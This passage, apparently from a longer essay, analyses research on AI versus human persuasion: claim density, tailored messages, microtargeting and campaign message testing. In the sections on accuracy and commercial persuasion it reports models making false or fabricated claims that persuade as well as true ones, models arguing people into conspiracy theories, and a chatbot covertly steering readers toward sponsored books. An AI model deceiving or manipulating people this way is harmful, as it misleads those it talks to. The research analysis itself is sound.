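| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | about 12 | about 29 | 9.7 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | about 37 | about 52 | 13.8 |

A claim here is a statement that a fact-checker could check. The debaters' total is calculated from the finding that coaching raised it by 1.6, or 54 percent. The figures for words per claim are rough because they come from multiplying averages.

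Unrestricted AI seems to state facts at about the same rate as debaters. Both make a claim every 50 or 60 words, but the AI writes about seven times as many words. When the AI had to be brief, it made a claim every 29 words, twice the debaters' rate, and still did no better than they did. If the debaters had mainly lacked facts, the restricted AI should have beaten them.

Coaching gave a similar result. The debaters made 50% more claims than before, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. That interval includes gains large enough to be useful, and the increase from three claims to between four and five was small compared with the AI's 37. The debaters were also unusually well informed, having done about 16 hours of paid research by then. A volunteer who saw the issue for the first time that evening might well run out of facts.

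The handicap leaves open whether length or speed made the difference, which matters to a campaign. If short replies were the problem, volunteers could paste in longer ones from a file, which the experiment didn't allow. If people lost interest while waiting, even short prepared answers would help if they arrived quickly. An experiment could separate the two by adding an AI that sends long replies after 92 seconds and another that sends short replies immediately.

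The participants' ratings weakly suggest that content mattered. Slowing the AI lowered its scores for strong arguments and for teaching people something by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale, but its scores for making people feel understood and for being enjoyable fell by only 6 or 7. However, someone who waits a minute and a half for three sentences may think less of the argument in them, so the ratings aren't conclusive.

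### How closely claims track persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues think the slowed AI lost its lead because it could make fewer claims. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation predicted the average persuasive effect with an R² of 0.89 (1 would be perfect prediction). In an analysis of individual conversations that controlled for the number of claims, AI no longer had a significant advantage over unaided humans.

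They measured claims on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 10 to 20 counts the same as going from 20 to 40. The difference between slowed and unrestricted AI is about 2.6 points for each doubling. At that rate, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims in a conversation, or eight a minute for 14 minutes. No reader could take in that much. So even if throughput explains the AI's lead, writing still faster probably wouldn't extend it far, because the limit would then belong to the audience.

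The fit is weaker evidence than the R² of 0.89 suggests. With only 13 points, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.96 by a rough calculation, and the groups differed in many ways besides their claims. The R² among humans alone was also 0.89, but the two experiments had only four groups of humans. The cause can't be determined from the individual conversations either, because interested people may be easier to persuade, and they also stay longer and hear more claims.

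The slowed AI's tie with the coached debaters is also a problem for the claim-density explanation. The slowed AI made about 12 claims and the debaters 4.6. If each doubling of claims adds 2.6 points, the AI should have won by 3 to 4 points. Humans may have some other advantage that made up the difference, or extra claims may add little when squeezed into three sentences. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the slowed AI in their analysis, humans did 1.4 points better than AI for the same number of claims, though the interval just includes zero.

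It is also unclear why more claims would persuade anyone. Each claim might persuade a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given reader. If so, a canvasser who guessed that argument would need only one claim. Or readers might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, in which case padding would work as well as knowledge. The researchers can't distinguish these explanations. They also suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less time to think of a reply.

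An earlier set of experiments came closer to varying information at random. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to language models about 707 political issues. For each conversation, a computer picked one of eight instructions for the model, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or present plenty of facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts raised agreement by 10.6 points, while a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible raised it by 8.3. The next best instruction beat the plain one by 1.4 points.

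Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the unrestricted AI of 2026, which made 25 more claims than the slowed one, should have gained 7.5 points. It gained 4.2, another sign that additional claims bring diminishing returns. Claim density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion that the 2025 design produced, and for 75 percent among models that had their developers' own training, whether or not they were then trained further.

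Random assignment makes these groups comparable, but telling a model to use facts changes the tone and structure of a conversation as well as the number of claims. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this instruction makes a model more persuasive, but weaker evidence that the number of claims is the cause.

### Whether the claims have to be true

Some of the added information was wrong. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81 percent of the claims accurate. But for a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, the share was 62 percent under the instruction to use facts and 78 percent under the other instructions. With the same instruction to use facts, the share for OpenAI's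 GPT-4.5 fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another.

GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. A smaller share of its claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, but people still read more accurate claims, at least 15 instead of fewer than 8. All of the persuasion could therefore have come from the true claims, with the false ones a by-product of making so many.

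The 2026 results make that less likely. If false claims had no effect, the number of accurate claims should predict persuasion better than the total number of claims, but it predicted persuasion less well (an R² of 0.75 instead of 0.89). With 13 data points, that gap isn't much evidence by itself, but data from the conversations support the same conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

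Deliberate falsehood doesn't seem to help either. When researchers in the 2025 study told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, the model became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Training models on successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points and also had no significant effect on persuasion.

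Persuaders in these experiments evidently needed a supply of plausible claims, but whether the claims were true mattered much less. Producing such claims takes less than knowing the subject, so an audience can't be relied on to reward the better-informed side. A campaign with opponents and journalists checking its messages has more reason to care about accuracy than a paid survey participant does.

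### Answering people's own evidence

The best case for knowledge as a limit on human persuaders comes from arguments with people who have studied the subject. Conspiracy theorists often know a great deal about their theory, and the people arguing with them usually don't. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change such beliefs had failed because the counterevidence was too general. Two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal may address neither person's reasons.

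In two studies, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. Given this account, GPT-4 Turbo argued against the theory in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about something else, such as whether dogs are better than cats. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second.

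These are the figures as first published. The journal later issued an expression of concern, which Retraction Watch covered in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In a summary from the journal's publisher, Phelan describes inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows that an error in merging code added to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, and belief still falls by about 20 percent of its starting level.

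By the original count, about 27 percent of the people who argued with the AI in the first study ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale. The rest still leaned towards the conspiracy theory, as the psychologist Sutton told Science News for *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. Sutton also argued that the longings behind such beliefs remain.

The AI's replies often ran to hundreds of words, so throughput might explain this result as well. Speed alone probably doesn't explain it, since participants had to watch a loading screen while the AI composed each reply. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of a sample of 128 claims as true and one as misleading, so here the AI could persuade without the errors of the 2025 models. But persuasion doesn't require accuracy, since *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*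 (2026) reports that models can also argue people into conspiracy theories.

A follow-up experiment, *Just the facts*, varied GPT-4's instructions across eight groups, with 1,297 people in all. The AI still reduced belief when it was concise, when it announced that it wanted to change people's minds, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. Politeness seems to matter little. Rand told NZ Herald, for *Chats with AI bots found to damp conspiracy theory beliefs*, that factual correction "without the niceties" worked just as well. The persuader also doesn't have to be recognizably a machine, according to *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*.

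The success of the concise version may be compatible with the handicap experiment, where brevity and delay together reduced the AI's effect by about 30 percent. If the eight groups were equal in size, each had about 160 people, and a comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of 3 to 4 points. A loss of 3 points, a quarter of a 12-point effect, could therefore have gone undetected. The AI also had each person's reasons from the start, so it may have needed fewer words to reach the point that mattered.

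*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested how much direct answers add to facts alone, in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. People who talked to an AI ended with weaker conspiracy beliefs than those who read a fact sheet or chatted about something irrelevant. The effect was 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.79 and 1.15 in the original reports of the two 2024 studies. Rand said in New Atlas's *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that for classic theories "there's a lot of debunking information around". There is much less for a new event, so we would expect a smaller effect if knowledge matters. The comparison is weak evidence, because the model, the theories and the control group had also changed.

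The 2025 political experiments give a rough upper limit on how much answering objections adds to persuasion. Conversations were more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message from the same model, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. The fixed messages had an effect of about 7 points, two thirds that of the conversations, without answering any objections. The remaining third includes the effect of extra text and time as well as any replies to objections. Most participants had probably thought less about the issue than conspiracy theorists have about their theories, so answers might have more effect on a committed opponent.

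### Stories and listening

People who practice deep canvassing rely on listening and personal stories, and would not expect a list of facts to change anyone's mind. A human could be better at listening and telling personal stories than a machine, which has no life of its own to talk about.

In the 2025 experiments, AI models were less persuasive when instructed to use deep canvassing than when given the plain instruction. This may be weak evidence about human canvassers, because the models had to draw out the other person's views before offering arguments, in conversations that averaged seven turns. The 2026 experiments provide some evidence about humans. Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, values or listening than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and AI's lead over them was 6 points. But the persuaders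 chose their own approach, and they may have saved stories for people who didn't respond to facts.

*Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which trained professional canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorized immigration. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser practised careful, non-judgmental listening. The story reduced prejudice and changed opinions on policy, and the effect was still there five weeks later. Listening made people think better of the canvasser and consider the subject more carefully, but the story worked just as well without it.

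*Harmony in political discourse* (2025) similarly reports that good listening made people more open to political opponents but did not change their political attitudes. In one of its studies, though, participants only watched a video of a listener and imagined being in the conversation.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that being heard changes people's opinions by itself. Listening could still help a canvasser keep a conversation going or bring out the objection that needs an answer.

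One story, which a canvasser can learn in an afternoon, had a lasting effect. That is hard to explain with any theory in which persuasion depends on the number of facts. Increasing claim density may be the best way to improve a text conversation about policy, but not the only way to change someone's mind.

### How much of the gap is knowledge

Throughput is the one limit that experiments have demonstrated for elite debaters. The slowed AI used more facts per sentence than they did but had no lead over them. It is less clear what limits ordinary volunteers, because nobody has tested them against a slowed AI in the same experiment.

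The 2026 experiments allow a rough comparison. Random laypeople achieved 4.7 points, slowed AI 9.7 and unrestricted AI about 14. Throughput explains the gap of about 4 points between slowed and unrestricted AI. Ignorance explains at most the 5-point gap between laypeople and slowed AI, and probably less, since low pay and short replies may also have held the laypeople back.

Among language models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones built with ten times the computing power were 1.8 points more persuasive, and their claims were more often accurate. All of the models could write far faster than a person, so human typing speed limited none of them. But larger models also write better, and the researchers link the models' persuasiveness partly to making more claims, so the greater accuracy may not have contributed.

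An experiment on volunteers could isolate the effect of knowledge more directly. Half of them would see a relevant fact on screen whenever the other person raised an objection, and the other half would see irrelevant facts. Everyone would type their own replies within the same time and word limits. If the relevant facts made no difference, campaigns could stop worrying about how much their volunteers know. If they closed most of the 5-point gap, a campaign could get much of the machine's advantage by having it supply facts to human canvassers.

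## Estimating what tailoring can add

Tailoring is an attempt to predict which argument matters most to each person and fit the message to it. A persuader who could predict this wouldn't need a long list of claims. Human campaigns usually manage a few scripts for a few groups, while a language model can write a new message for every voter. But tailoring only helps if the message that works best varies from person to person.

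### The ceiling and its formula

Suppose a campaign has k messages that are equally persuasive on average. On any particular person, each message works a bit better or worse than average, and these person-specific differences have a standard deviation of σ. The campaign predicts them from what it knows about the person, with an accuracy of r (the correlation between the predicted and true differences). If everyone gets the message with the highest predicted effect, then

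*gain over one message for everyone ≈ r × σ × E(k)*

where E(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. E(k) is 0.56 for two messages, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand.

With ten messages, a σ of 2 percentage points and an accuracy of 0.3, the gain is 0.3 × 2 × 1.54, or about 0.9 points. Perfect predictions would raise it to 3.1 points, the most any persuader could gain by choosing among those ten messages. With accuracy still at 0.3, writing a thousand messages instead of ten would raise the gain only to 1.9 points, so a machine's ability to produce endless versions adds less than one might expect.

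The formula assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, the messages are equally good on average, and a person's response to one message is unrelated to their response to another. Real messages usually break the last two assumptions, which tends to lower the gain. Some people are easier to persuade by any message, and knowing who they are doesn't help a campaign choose between messages. If people's responses to different messages have correlation ρ, the useful part of σ shrinks to σ√(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve the gain.

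A difference in the messages' average effects can reduce the gain from tailoring even more. With the same σ and r as before, tailoring adds 0.34 points if the two messages are equally good on average, but only 0.05 if one is a point better, because the campaign can rarely identify somebody on whom the worse message would work better.

*When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) describes two invented experiments in which a company texts its customers one of two offers. Income changes customers' responses by the same amount in both experiments. In the first, customers spend an average of 24.5 with one offer and 26.5 with the other, and choosing the offer by income raises the average to 26.9. In the second, the averages are 19.5 and 31.5. Tailoring adds nothing there because the same offer brings in more spending at every income.

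Shchetkina and Berman then applied five common methods of personalization to two large field experiments on flu vaccination, which had tested 22 and 19 different nudges. Tailoring improved on the best single nudge by 4 percent in the first experiment, run with Walmart, and by 18 percent in the second. Most of the difference arose because responses to the same nudge varied more in the second experiment, largely because it had more relevant information about the people in it. In both experiments, the most promising way to increase the gain was to use nudges whose effects were less correlated. They also found that adding messages can reduce the gain from tailoring, presumably because one of the new messages may work better for nearly everyone.

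### Choosing an advertisement or writing a new one

Nobody can observe a person-specific effect directly, because the same person can't both see a message and not see it. Researchers can instead randomize whether people get a tailored message or the best untailored one, which measures the whole product of the formula.

*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) estimated the benefit of tailoring in two stages. The researchers first showed video advertisements about an immigration bill or a universal basic income to more than 23,000 people and trained a statistical model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. They then assigned more than 5,000 new participants to see the model's choice, the best advertisement from the first stage or a random advertisement, or to a control group. Tailoring could be 70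 percent more effective than showing everybody the best advertisement, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*.

That is a large gain. If the best advertisement moved opinion by 5 points, tailoring would add 3.5. With ten messages and an accuracy of 0.3, a gain of that size would require σ to be 7.6 points instead of 2. Responses to these advertisements may have varied that much, although the 49 presidential advertisements from 2016 worked about equally well on Democrats, Republicans and independents.

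The advantage also depended on the subject. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports in a summary of the paper that tailoring more than doubled the persuasive effect when the subject was immigration. In a further test, where the campaign could choose which issue to raise with each person, tailoring did no better than a single well-tested advertisement. Tailoring to several personal characteristics worked no better than tailoring to one, such as party. A campaign may therefore get most of the available gain from information it already holds, and a machine with much richer profiles of people may add little.

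In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write the messages. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten personal details, including age, occupation and party, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group saw a 200-word message tailored to their details, one saw a message tailored to somebody with different details, one saw a general message, and the control group saw none. Across four political issues, the general message raised support by 6.2 points, the correctly tailored one by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.1.

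Correct tailoring did 1.4 points worse than the general message, but the difference could be due to chance. Working back from the published p-value gives an interval of about −3.6 to +0.8 points for the gain from tailoring, which just excludes even the 0.9 points in the worked example. Each additional detail added 0.13 points on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The results varied by issue. On sanctions against China, tailoring reduced the effect from 11.9 points to 7.3. On support for NATO, correctly tailored messages had an effect of 5.6 points, compared with 1.0 for wrongly tailored ones and 8.4 for the general message. So GPT-4 may have matched messages to people with some success, but lost more persuasive effect by moving away from its strongest general argument. The formula leaves out this loss because it assumes a choice among finished messages of equal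 quality.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, or reduce them to stereotypes. This may explain why Tappin and colleagues got a better result against a tougher baseline. Their model had learned from the responses of thousands of people, whereas GPT-4 had to guess. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts stress that they tested one model with one style of instruction, and that other methods may do better.

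*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments from May 2024. They tested whether GPT-4 could change the views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on the role of teachers' political views in the classroom. Messages that used people's background and opinions were not clearly more persuasive than general ones. However, the experiments could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points, so they could easily have missed a gain of 0.9 points.

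The much larger political experiments that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025 also tested personalization, which had a smaller effect than the other methods they tried. Further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and changing the model's instructions raised it by as much as 27 percent. Together, the tests of AI-written messages are consistent with a small gain from stored data, but a campaign would probably gain more by improving the message it sends to everyone. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) found small but meaningful differences in persuasiveness among 617 real campaign advertisements. A campaign can exploit those differences by testing its advertisements and running the most persuasive one, without knowing anything about individual voters.

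### Baselines and outcomes

Some of the most impressive results come from comparing tailored messages with alternatives that are easier to beat. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz and colleagues reported three field experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people. They used Facebook activity to estimate how extraverted or open to new experiences people were, and matched advertisements to those traits. The matched advertisements drew up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones.

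Comparing matched advertisements with mismatched ones overstates what tailoring adds. By the formula, picking the better of two messages for each person gains 0.56 × r × σ over sending everyone the same one, and picking the worse loses just as much. The gap between matched and mismatched messages is therefore twice the gain a campaign would get from tailoring. The absolute effect can also be small. If only 2 people in 10,000 would have bought the product anyway, 50 percent more purchases means one extra buyer per 10,000 people.

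The 2017 design has another weakness, because Facebook decides which members of an audience see an advertisement. If it shows the matched version to people who were already more likely to buy, the advertisement will look more persuasive than it is. Haenschen (2022) ran a field test of political advertisements aimed at particular groups, with about 2.1 million showings. They reached only about 35 percent of the intended audience, probably because Facebook preferred people it expected to be receptive. Advertisements on abortion rights showed some signs of an effect among women, but the programme as a whole had no effect on turnout.

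*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a consistent but small advantage for political advertisements that fit a person's personality, across four studies. In a simulation, better matching persuaded 2,490 more people per 100,000. But the simulation counted people as persuaded based on how persuasive they would rate the advertisement, not on whether they changed their minds.

In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, the researcher Tom Stafford reanalysed data from this work and showed that ratings varied enormously between people, considerably between advertisements, and much less between personalized and unpersonalized versions. The large differences between people don't imply a large gain from tailoring, since somebody who rates every advertisement highly is no easier to match to a particular one. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) are more favourable,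 calling the benefits of microtargeting well established in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

The strongest-sounding result for conversations comes from online debates. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate GPT-4 or another person, and gave some debaters their opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) describes GPT-4 as about 80 percent more persuasive with this information.

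The 80 percent is how much the odds that someone ends the debate in greater agreement rise when they debate GPT-4 with their personal details instead of a human. If a human would move 30 people out of 100, raising the odds by 80 percent means that GPT-4 would move about 44. Some of that lead may come from GPT-4's general skill. Without the personal details, its lead over humans wasn't statistically significant, but this alone doesn't show that the details helped. To measure what the details add, we need to compare GPT-4 with them to GPT-4 without them.

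| Study | What fits the person | Baseline | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | Choice of finished advertisement | Best single advertisement | Policy opinion | 70% larger effect |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4 text using personal details | General GPT-4 text | Policy opinion | 1.4 points lower, not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | GPT-4 text using background and views | General GPT-4 text | Policy opinion | No clear difference |
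| *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* | Advertisement matched to personality | Mismatched or unpersonalized advertisement | Clicks and purchases | Up to 40% and 50% more |
| Salvi and colleagues (2025) | GPT-4 debate replies using personal details | Human debater | Greater agreement | About 80% higher odds |

### Stored data and live answers

A campaign can look up a voter's age and party before a conversation starts, but it probably can't find out that she opposes a new bus lane because it would remove the parking outside her mother's house. A canvasser can learn this in a minute by asking, and can then talk about parking.

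Asking can therefore improve predictions much more than adding another column to a database. If it raised r from 0.3 to 0.6 in the worked example, the gain would double to 1.8 points. A conversation also lets the persuader try a second argument if the first one fails. Human canvassers can do all this too, and Working America's script already asked voters which issue mattered most to them. A machine's advantage would be having a good answer ready for more of the replies.

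The evidence on whether responding to people live makes a message more persuasive is mixed. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, an AI that addressed people's own reasons did better than a fact sheet, and in the 2025 political experiments conversations beat fixed messages by about 3 points. But Argyle and colleagues found that a six-turn conversation with GPT-4 was no more persuasive than one general message, even though the model had the person's background and replies. Their conversations lasted a few minutes at most, which may have left little time to find and answer an objection.

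Conversations also add text and time, which makes the effect of tailoring hard to isolate. In Timm and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini moved people towards its side in 51 percent of debates when it combined personalization with invented statistics, compared with 32 percent for fixed arguments written by humans. Only 33 people took part, and the comparison can't separate the effect of tailoring from that of the statistics or the debate itself.

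*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found a much larger effect on shopping. In the experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles had secretly been marked as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22 percent of the time when a search engine put those books near the top, 27 percent when a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, and 61 percent when the chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them.

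Both chatbots could respond to what a reader asked for, so conversation alone wasn't enough to produce the effect. The persuasive chatbot could both tailor its pitch to the reader's request and praise the sponsored books. No group received the same pitch without the tailoring, so the study can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of praise. Readers had come to choose a book and had little reason to resist a recommendation, whereas a voter may already have an opinion to defend.

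## Learning from feedback

Most people get better at their jobs by seeing the results of their work, but human persuaders rarely see theirs. When they do, the difference between a good approach and a slightly better one is easy to miss. A canvasser who talks to a voter in September may never learn how that person voted, and can't know how they would have voted without the visit. An online bookshop finds out within minutes whether its chatbot has sold a sponsored book.

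### How many conversations it takes

Suppose a canvasser wants to know which of two scripts wins more votes. The number of people who must hear each script is

*people per script ≈ 15.7 × s² / d²*

where s is the standard deviation of the outcome and d is the true difference between the scripts. The 15.7 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If about half the voters support the candidate, s is 50 percentage points. When one script is better by 1 point, the test takes 15.7 × 2,500, or about 39,000 people per script.

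The professional canvassers studied by Hackenburg and colleagues typically had about 10,000 conversations over a career. If one of them had chosen between two scripts at random each time and somehow learned how everyone voted, they could have reliably detected a difference between the scripts only if it was at least 2.8 percentage points.

A canvasser doesn't need proof that a script is better to pick it. After 500 conversations, a script that is truly 1 point better would be ahead 59 percent of the time. After 10,000, it would be ahead 84 percent of the time, but holding that many conversations to make one decision would take a career.

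Better measurement greatly reduces the number of people needed to test a script. If researchers ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, results vary by roughly 18 points instead of 50, and the test needs about 5,100 people per script. A canvasser can't easily ask people to fill out two questionnaires on the doorstep.

Fundraisers see their results, because people either give or don't. The canvassers in the 2026 experiments worked for a firm that had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors for Save the Children, yet AI raised more than they did for the same charity in text conversations. Seeing their results had not made these canvassers as good as the AI, although they had learned to fundraise by talking rather than typing.

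### Advertisers with millions of customers

Large companies have far more data than a canvasser and can see what people buy, but they also struggle to measure whether their persuasion worked. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 field experiments in which major American retailers and brokerages spent $2.8 million on digital advertising. The median confidence interval for the return on this spending was more than 100 percentage points wide. A company with an interval from −50 to +50 percent can't tell whether it lost half its money or made a 50 percent profit.

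The 2013 working paper *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* works through a typical retail campaign. The advertising costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer makes 50 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales. To earn a 25 percent return, the campaign must raise sales by 35 cents per person. Customers spend an average of $7 over the period, with a standard deviation of $75, because most buy little or nothing and a few buy a lot. An experiment with 200,000 people would miss this profitable campaign 74 percent of the time, while one with 2 million would detect it about 95 percent of the time. Telling a 15 percent return from a 5 percent loss would typically take hundreds of millions of person-weeks of data.

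Measuring an advertisement's effect is even harder without an experiment. If an advertisement costs half a cent to show and each extra sale brings $30 of profit, it breaks even by persuading one person in 6,000. Advertisers aim at likely customers, so suppose the people who see it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than the people who don't. That difference is 600 times the effect the company is trying to measure. A canvasser who learns from experience has the same problem if friendlier people are more likely to open the door.

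Lewis and Rao argue that feedback this weak puts little pressure on companies to correct bad decisions. They found that otherwise similar companies in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising. They caution that their results may not apply to small companies or new products.

### Professional judgement

If experience teaches persuaders so little, professionals should be poor judges of what works. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. They asked members of the public and people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organizations to predict the effectiveness of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues. The professionals did no better than the public, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

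*Predicting Success of Political Messages Is a Challenge*, in The Democratic Strategist, quotes an abstract that gives poor intuition about which messages work as a possible reason why political persuasion has such limited effects. If that is right, campaigns often send weak messages when they could send stronger ones. But people would also predict badly if the messages were all about equally good, because there would be little difference to predict.

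Expertise does sometimes help. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people forecast the effects of seven messages that encouraged Americans to wear masks. Academics and behavioural science practitioners forecast the effects more accurately than laypeople, though all three groups overestimated them.

Small experiments can mislead people as well. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes tests of brief appeals early in the COVID-19 pandemic. An appeal to reciprocity had looked promising, but it did no better than a standard health message when the researchers repeated the experiment about two weeks later. The first result may have been luck, or Americans may have made up their minds about the pandemic by then.

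### What large-scale testing finds

Campaigns can test their advertisements on survey participants instead of relying on intuition. Hewitt and colleagues analysed all 146 experiments on candidate advertisements that the firm Swayable ran for Democratic and left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020, with about half a million respondents. Using every test avoids publication bias, although four of the researchers have a financial interest in Swayable.

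| Elections | Average effect on vote choice, points | Spread of true effects, points | Average for the best of ten, points | People per advertisement to detect a difference of one spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly below president | 2.27 | 1.42 | 4.5 | 19,000 |
| 2020, below president | 1.18 | 0.47 | 1.9 | 178,000 |
| 2020, president | 0.85 | 0.34 | 1.4 | 340,000 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the advertisements' effects after removing chance variation, and the last two columns are calculated from it. The best of ten advertisements is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean, so a presidential campaign that could always identify it would raise the effect of its advertising by about 60 percent. The sample sizes assume a yes-or-no outcome. Swayable's tests needed fewer people because they measured support on an 11-point scale and often adjusted for party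 and other characteristics, but they averaged only about 350 to 720 people per advertisement.

When messages differ only slightly in persuasiveness, a campaign gains less from finding the best one. Finding it also takes longer, because halving the difference quadruples the sample needed to detect it.

A campaign also can't rely on what it learned in the last election. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants rate the advertisements for features such as tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts. Features that predicted success in 2018 generally did not predict it in 2020. In 39 comparisons across elections, only one feature had a consistent, statistically significant relationship with effectiveness. Pushier advertisements did more to improve opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but pushiness had no consistent relationship with voting intentions.

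Testing still looks worthwhile. The researchers simulated Senate campaigns that paid $15,000 to make each advertisement and $2.50 for each test participant. Every $200 of untested advertising won one vote. A campaign with $5 million would win about 25,000 votes without testing and 15,000 more with it. A campaign with $1 million would win 5,000 without testing and 1,600 more with it, because it could afford fewer tests and less airtime for the best advertisement. The best strategy was to spend 10 to 13 percent of the media budget on testing. These gains depend on an untested assumption that the differences between advertisements' effects shrink in the field by the same proportion as the average effect.

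Experiments can also help a campaign choose whom to talk to, and voters may differ more than advertisements do. Working America used early experiments to find persuadable groups, and its targeting gained an estimated 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race. Kalla and Broockman report in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters* that these groups were still persuadable up to election day in follow-up studies. In another state, the targeting gained 9.3 votes per 100 conversations in a Senate race.

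A difference of 5.6 points between two groups of voters is much easier to detect than a difference of 1 point. A national organization could detect it with about 10,000 people, half of them in a control group, if it knew in advance which groups to compare. That is too many people for a single canvasser.

### Few rules to learn

Persuaders could learn faster if lessons from one campaign applied to the next. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, looked for such lessons in 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The studies covered 30 choices in writing a message, such as whether to tell a story or mention the opposing side's arguments. The median effect on persuasiveness, expressed as a correlation, was about 0.10.

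This difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, or roughly 10 percentage points on an evenly split outcome, though O'Keefe and Hoeken call it small. It is much larger than the differences in the Swayable archive, where even the 2018 spread is about 0.03 standard deviations. Choosing well between two messages may therefore matter more outside election campaigns. The review also compares messages with each other, so two highly effective messages would show no difference if they worked equally well.

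The larger obstacle is that results vary between studies. For 28 of the 30 choices, the range of likely results in a new study included both an advantage and a disadvantage for the message that was better on average. Specifying two conditions, such as a particular style of humour and an uninvolved audience, hardly helped, as 211 of 214 ranges still included both.

Giving more evidence reliably persuaded people better than giving less, which fits the later finding that AI models persuade better when they make more factual claims. The other dependable choice was to confuse people briefly before restating a request. A persuader would have to test most of the other choices again in each setting. Particular messages may differ in useful ways, but there may be few rules that a canvasser could learn once and keep using.

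### Coaching the debaters

Eight hours of coaching raised the elite debaters' effect by 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from zero, even though it gave them much better feedback than working canvassers get. Until then, Hackenburg and colleagues had told them nothing about how persuasive they were. The coaching tool showed how far the other person's opinion had moved in each old conversation, along with the AI's instructions and alternative replies. No group of debaters returned without coaching, so some of any gain may have come from practice.

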